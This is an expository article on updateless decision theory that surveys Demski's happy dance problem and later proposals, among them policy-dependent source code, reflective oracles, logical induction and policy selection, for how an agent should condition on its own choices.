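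On the first approach, counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened. Before acting, the robot is uncertain what it will do, and it chooses by asking what follows if it takes each action. It updates on its observations first, so the approach leads to timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory. Taylor acknowledges that such an agent is inconsistent over time in the counterfactual mugging. The agent can also trap itself by becoming sure that it will take X. "If I take Y, something terrible happens" is then true as a material conditional because the agent won't take Y, and the agent may take X for that reason.

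The second approach, which Taylor favoured in the post, is policy-dependent source code. A program can't have two different policies, so a robot that would have done Y on seeing "my code is A" must have some other code, perhaps B, and so would not have seen that its code was A. The robot imagines changing its whole policy, and the approach leads to UDT.

Demski replied that the happy dance problem makes the material conditional look like the wrong thing to condition on. Taylor answered that an agent considering the dance should already have updated on the money. Demski agreed that this avoids the problem. For an agent that knows the money has come, "not M, or H" is true exactly when H is, so conditioning on the material conditional is the same as conditioning on the act. But Demski still took the problem as a sign that an updateless agent needs something else.

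They also disagreed about whether "the code outputs H on input M" is a counterfactual at all. Taylor regarded conditioning on it as ordinary conditioning. Demski proposed that a real counterfactual can be true or false whether or not its "if" part holds. The material conditional fails this test because it is always true when no money comes. The conditional probability of dancing given the money fails because it is undefined if money is impossible. The statement about the code passes, so Demski concluded that anyone who uses it has already accepted a kind of counterfactual. Taylor replied that, when the input comes from the senses, the statement is just a logical fact about the program, and that the post argued only against *logical* counterfactuals.

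Demski's main objection to policy-dependent source code was that different code would have had different causes. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between left, which pays 10, and right, which pays 5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a version of itself that goes right despite everything it has learned. It might conclude that such agents mostly exist in strange worlds where right pays 100, and so go right. Taylor thought rival approaches had a similar problem. He compared the case to the smoking lesion and expected policy-dependent source code to have much in common with EDT. An agent that treats its code as depending on its policy could dance on seeing the money if it thought the makers of dancing agents were more generous.

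One way to limit such inferences is to change the code as little as possible. A reader of *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* suggested imagining a program exactly like A except that it outputs Y in this one situation, and Taylor accepted this as a specific form of the proposal. It would give the answers Demski wants if the agent also leaves the program's history unchanged. A predictor that read the edited program would then change its prediction, while the chance of the pile of money would stay the same. Taylor, however, thought that imagining different code had implications for the past, including what the programmers had done. Another reader objected that nothing determines which alternative program to imagine. Taylor agreed, but added that the choice doesn't matter in most decision problems. Taylor has since said that policy-dependent source code works less well than it seemed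 to at the time.

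## Where an agent's beliefs about its own policy come from

In Demski's table, the agent has an 80% chance of dancing if it gets the money. But a sensible updateless agent wouldn't dance, and an agent that understood itself would presumably know that. A reader raised this objection in the comments on *The Happy Dance Problem* in April 2019, adding that Demski had used the same argument against the smoking lesion problem. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski had called that problem ill-posed because it assumes that people with the lesion are more likely to smoke, even though they won't be inclined to smoke at all if they follow EDT and know the facts.

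Demski agreed that this was a serious issue, which had not come up while writing the post, and offered a series of defenses and replies to them. The easiest defense is that the smoking lesion argument concerned agents that learn. An agent that learns should notice how it behaves, while an updateless agent keeps its original prior, which may be wrong about its behavior. Demski did not find this very satisfying, because being wrong about oneself seems a "particularly damning sort of failure" even for an agent that never updates. The alternative is to give the agent a self-consistent prior, under which the agent's predicted action matches the action it chooses using that prior.

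### Priors that confirm themselves

Such a prior has to avoid the paradox that could arise if an agent looked up the prediction and did the opposite. Demski suggested building the prior with something like a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will output, even programs that consult the oracle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "liar" program that queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A reflective oracle may answer at random when the true probability exactly equals the one in the question. It avoids contradiction by answering yes half the time, so that the liar outputs 1 half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist as mathematical objects.

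However, a self-consistent prior doesn't necessarily stop the dance. Demski observed that an agent using the material conditional has two of them, and that in one it expects to dance. Demski gave no figures, but the formulas already given for the material conditional supply them. With a 50% chance of money:

| Agent's probability of dancing if the money comes | Value of dancing | Value of keeping still | What the agent does |
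|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $450 | $0 | dances |
| 80% | $400 | $167 | dances |
| 50% | $300 | $333 | keeps still |
| 0% | $0 | $500 | keeps still |

The original 80% is not self-consistent, because an agent that starts with it always dances. But correcting it to 100% strengthens the case for dancing.

An agent that is certain to dance thinks all the worlds with money are worlds where it dances. When it supposes that it keeps still, it rules them all out, so keeping still seems to guarantee that it gets nothing. The size of the embarrassment then hardly matters. Even if dancing were as bad as losing $999, the agent would value dancing at $0.50 and do it.

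The two values are equal at the threshold found earlier, a probability of about 0.54, so an agent that broke ties by dancing with exactly that probability would also be self-consistent. But a slight change in its belief would move it towards one of the two certainties.

The objection is weaker against Garrabrant's definition 2, the probabilistic conditional. Under that definition, the agent stays still regardless of what it expected to do, so the only self-consistent prior is the one that predicts it will stay still. Observation counterfactuals have a different problem. The agent can condition on dancing code only if it gives that code some small probability, such as 0.1%, and the value of dancing then depends entirely on how that 0.1% is divided between worlds with money and worlds without.

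### Choosing the better prior

Demski finds that having the agent or its designer choose the better of the two certainties requires another counterfactual. The agent would keep still, since that is worth $500 and dancing is worth $450. But an agent with the dancing prior values keeping still at $0, and the $500 appears only in the other prior. Comparing $450 with $500 therefore requires asking what would happen if the agent had a different prior. No conditional probability in either prior answers that, so the agent again needs more than a probability distribution over actions and outcomes.

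This kind of selection can also go wrong with the transparent boxes. If the predictor consults the same oracle as the agent, then selecting the prior in which the agent leaves the small box also selects the prediction, so the large box is full. But if the predictor recomputes the oracle in a slightly different way, selecting a prior gives the agent no control over the prediction, although intuitively the prediction still depends on what the agent would do. Demski also asks what a policy would be if the agent's observations included the oracle's answers.

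Demski considers a more radical possibility, that it was a mistake to give the agent probabilities for its own actions. Perhaps the decision is made while the self-consistent prior is being constructed, leaving nothing to decide afterwards. Demski doesn't develop this idea, and stands by the original post as a "cautionary tale about how not to define UDT". A proof that the material conditional works once self-reference is handled properly could change that, but Demski conjectures that the conditional would run into some other problem.

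An example from *Smoking Lesion Steelman* supports the suspicion that accurate self-prediction isn't enough. Half of a population of robots enjoy smoking and half don't, and a hunter destroys every robot that enjoys it, whether or not it smokes. The robots act on their preferences but know only what they can infer about them from their actions. All of them occasionally experiment at random, and if they follow EDT, the ones that enjoy smoking end up smoking only slightly more often than this experimentation would produce. If they smoked no more than that, smoking wouldn't be evidence that a robot enjoys it, so they would start choosing to smoke. If they smoked much more, smoking would be strong evidence that the hunter will destroy them, so they would stop. The robots' beliefs about how often each type smokes are correct, yet they give up a harmless pleasure to avoid evidence that they will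 be destroyed. Demski adds that choosing a policy in advance wouldn't help them, but concedes that a robot this ignorant of itself is badly designed.

Recent work on reflective oracles leaves a similar choice open. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) applies them to Self-AIXI, an idealised agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. The paper notes that one way of defining an action's value would make Self-AIXI a kind of causal decision theorist instead of an evidential one, so an agent's model of itself does not settle how it should suppose that it takes an action.

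### Beliefs that improve with computation

A logical inductor approaches consistent beliefs gradually, whereas a reflective oracle provides them all at once. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats the probability of each mathematical statement as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. Many simple trading programs buy and sell these shares. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader that runs efficiently and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits.

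This requirement makes the prices reflect patterns long before anyone can prove the individual statements. For example, if there is no quick way to predict the distant digits of π, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" settles at about 10 cents for large *n*. A logical inductor also learns about the outputs of programs and about its own prices. "This code outputs 'dance' when its input is the arrival of the money" is a statement about a program, so a logical inductor can price it. Dai hoped for roughly this when proposing to condition on statements about the agent's program.

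It is hard to decide which prices to treat as the prior. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, a follow-up from June 2019, Demski points out that thinking longer is a kind of updating, which UDT is supposed to avoid. But the earliest prices can be almost anything, because the guarantees that Garrabrant and colleagues prove hold only in the long run. An agent that relied on those prices could dance because it happened to start out believing that dancers get rich.

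### Letting an early inductor choose the policy

Two weeks after posting the happy dance problem, Demski proposed a compromise in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). The agent faces a sequence of decision problems. In problem number *n*, it proceeds as follows:

1. It runs a logical inductor for *f*(*n*) steps, where *f*(*n*) is much smaller than *n*. The logarithm of *n* would do.
2. It uses these early prices to choose a policy. A policy here is a program that takes the prices of a more developed inductor as input and outputs an action.
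3. It runs the inductor for the full *n* steps, gives the resulting prices to the chosen policy, and takes the action that comes out.

Occasionally, the agent picks a policy at random instead, so that it finds out what the different policies lead to.

Demski compares this to observation counterfactuals, with the later prices as the observation. The policy specifies what the agent would do for every set of prices the longer run might produce, including sets that never arise. The early inductor chooses between policies by ordinary conditioning, but it does so while it knows so little that the choice is still evidence about the rest of the world.

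Demski doesn't apply the method to the happy dance, but it should work if the agent faced the dance many times. When the agent picks policies at random, it gets the money equally often whether it picks dancing or keeping still. The early inductor would learn this, so the agent would keep still. With the transparent boxes, a predictor that can compute the agent's choice of policy fills the large box when the policy is to leave the small one, and the early inductor would learn that too. Experience could therefore supply the missing information about how the agent's code relates to the money. MacDermott and colleagues similarly suggested assigning decision rules to agents at random.

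Demski works through several other problems:

- **Counterfactual mugging with a mathematical coin.** Omega bases its demand on a mathematical fact instead of a coin toss. The agent pays as long as the early inductor can't work out the fact.
- **A predictor with less computing power than the agent.** In this version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can calculate exactly what the predictor did, which tempts it to take both boxes. But it chooses its policy before making that calculation, and if the predictor can work out which policy it chooses, the agent does best by leaving the small box.
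- **Blackmail over a possible disaster.** The agent refuses to pay, because the disaster is equally likely under either policy.
- **Planting flowers.** A creator runs an agent only if it will predictably plant flowers, which the agent finds costly but better than not existing. The agent plants them if it chooses its policy before it knows that it exists. If its creator gives it its own existence as an axiom, this may fail.

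All of these answers depend on the choice of *f*. If *f* grows too quickly, the early inductor's beliefs already reflect the information the agent was supposed to ignore. If it grows too slowly, the agent spends longer choosing policies based on poor beliefs. Demski offers no principle for choosing the right growth rate, and calls the whole method "just a dirty trick".

Richard Ngo asked in the comments whether an even earlier inductor could decide how to use the early one. Martín Soto replied that extra layers protect the agent from learning too much, but leave the first choice to an inductor that knows even less. Soto thinks the problem has no general solution, because that would require knowing in advance which information to update on. Demski would prefer to rely on human intuitions about this.

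Policy selection also fails on Troll Bridge, a problem in which a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it for a bad reason, such as random experimentation. *Troll Bridge* explains that an agent based on a logical inductor can cross safely for a long time, then stop because it finds a seemingly valid proof that crossing leads to disaster. Choosing a slower *f* only delays the point at which the agent stops crossing.

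If policy selection is right, there may be no single correct set of counterfactuals for the agent to discover. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* describes a series of them, one for each amount of computing the agent might do before it chooses. At some stages the agent's conditional beliefs behave much as people want counterfactuals to, but nothing marks any stage as the correct one.

### What an agent learns from a full box

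Demski's 2019 post *CDT=EDT=UDT* (the initials stand for causal, evidential and updateless decision theory) examines an agent that uses a logical inductor without first choosing a policy. Apart from occasional random experiments, the agent takes whatever action has the highest expected utility by the inductor's current prices. It repeatedly faces the transparent boxes, with a perfect predictor that simulates how it would respond to seeing both boxes full.

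The real agent therefore sees a full box only on rounds when it leaves the small one, whatever its algorithm normally does. So as it gains experience, the probability it gives to leaving the small box, given that the large one is full, rises towards 100%.

The agent also never finds out what happens if it sees a full box and takes both, so its belief about this can be anything. A designer can fix that belief in advance by including a wealthy trader. If the trader bets that taking both would be catastrophic, the agent leaves the small box. If the trader bets that it would be wonderful, the agent's algorithm takes both on seeing a full box. The real agent then sees a full box only on the rare rounds when it is about to leave the small box as an experiment. Yet the agent is still almost certain that it leaves the small box whenever the large one is full.

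The same logical inductor correctly learns the mathematical fact that the agent's algorithm outputs "take both" when its input is a full box, but the agent doesn't use this fact to predict its response to a full box. In the terms of the happy dance problem, it answers a question about its code correctly but learns the wrong observation counterfactuals. Its mistake differs from the unexplained 80% in Demski's table because this agent's experience supports its belief. The happy dance problem has no predictor to filter experience, so an agent that sometimes received money would see whether it danced. A learning agent could hardly keep believing it had an 80% chance of dancing if it never danced.

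As a remedy, Demski proposed that the agent simulate itself in situations it hasn't encountered and train its observation counterfactuals on what the simulated agent does. It could then compare how often the large box was full in rounds where its code would have taken both boxes and in rounds where it would have left the small one. An agent facing the happy dance could do the same with the worlds where no money came. It would run its own code on the false input "the money came", sort the rounds by the result, and check whether the money was connected to the kind of code it was running, which is the information that *The Happy Dance Problem* couldn't account for.

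The comparison works only if the agent's response varies from round to round. It also yields a correlation, so an evidential agent could still manage the news. Demski had not managed to turn the idea into a working algorithm. Demski later added a note to the post, withdrawing support for its general direction but standing by most of its observations.

Demski took another approach in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), which argues that a bettor can exploit any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. Demski therefore wants the two to agree in real situations, but without the agent calculating one from the other, so that they can still differ inside a hypothetical argument such as the one in Troll Bridge. Demski says that none of the post's proposals deals with problems like counterfactual mugging, so they do not resolve the updateless case.

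### Statements too long to have a price

*Understanding Trust* (Demski et al., 2025) returns to conditioning on responses. Its version of UDT 1.0 conditions on "policy-points", which each pair one observation with one action. The agent's own language includes the symbol for the policy, so a policy-point means something like "I do this when I see that".

One of the paper's theorems assumes that the agent is certain it follows UDT 1.0 but doesn't know which actions UDT 1.0 will recommend. This requires less self-knowledge than the objection to the happy dance does. An agent that could instantly work out every consequence of its beliefs would deduce its own action and give the alternatives a probability of zero. Demski and colleagues therefore need an account of what they call computational uncertainty, the uncertainty of an agent that hasn't finished thinking. They start from logical induction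 and run into two obstacles.

The early prices are again a bad prior. Demski and colleagues want a bad prior to do little harm if the agent gets better information later. They illustrate this with a variation on counterfactual mugging, in which Omega uses a biased coin, with every degree of bias equally likely, and shows the agent some practice tosses first. If Omega bases the reward on what the agent would have done after seeing those same tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over every sequence of tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the tosses and pay.

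In general, an updateless agent acts as if it had updated when its response to one observation has almost no effect on how likely the observations are, or on how well things go after the others. One can check this in the happy dance by writing φ for a policy:

E[*u* | φ] = P(money | φ) × E[*u* | φ, money] + P(no money | φ) × E[*u* | φ, no money]

The last term is zero because the outcome with no money is worth $0. If φ leaves the chance of money at 50%, the comparison reduces to $900 against $1,000, as it does for an agent that has already seen the money. The material conditional doesn't leave the chance at 50%. Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to guarantee the right behavior for an agent uncertain about computations, partly because it's unclear what such an agent's observations are.

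They suggest treating the agent's complete list of beliefs as its observation, which leads to the second obstacle. UDT needs a probability for each observation the agent might make, so it would need probabilities for statements like "tomorrow my prices will be exactly these". At any given time, a logical inductor has prices for only finitely many statements. A statement that lists all those prices is far longer than any statement on the list, so it has no price itself. The policy-point "if my prices are exactly these, I dance" is longer still. A smaller version of this problem came up in 2017 with policy selection. The number *n* could be too long for the early inductor to have sensible beliefs about, so the agent had to reason about an unspecified problem with the same value of *f*.

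Sam Eisenstat proposed a repair in unpublished work, which Demski and colleagues describe. Eisenstat keeps the inductor's prices for short statements, apart from some rounding, and uses extra rules to assign probabilities to long ones. If the agent supposes that tomorrow's price list will be Q, its probability for any statement must be that statement's price on Q. The statement's present price must also be the average of its prices on tomorrow's possible lists, weighted by each list's probability. Thinking for another day then amounts to ordinary conditioning on the observation "the list is Q".

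These rules still permit an agent to hold the strange belief that its prices are certain never to change, even though its prices for short statements suggest otherwise. The agent would then have considered every new thought impossible before having it.

Demski and colleagues conjecture that two more conditions would help:

- **Coherent expectations.** The expected value of a sum should equal the sum of the expected values, even for quantities that only long statements describe.
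- **Universal instantiation.** To the extent that the agent believes something about every case, it should believe it about each particular case, however long the description. Martín Soto suggested this condition.

Both conditions are meant to extend what the agent knows about the consequences of its behavior from short statements to long ones, so that it can condition sensibly on a policy-point. Demski and colleagues think that some version of these conditions would let UDT 1.0 work for an agent that is still thinking, but they haven't proved it. An earlier attempt by Soto and Demski produced a version of UDT that they describe as not very good.

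Even if the conjecture is right, the conditions would pass on mistaken beliefs as readily as correct ones. Suppose an agent's short statements include the false generalisation that agents who would dance for money are more likely to get it. Universal instantiation would then lead the agent to believe this about itself, and it could still dance.
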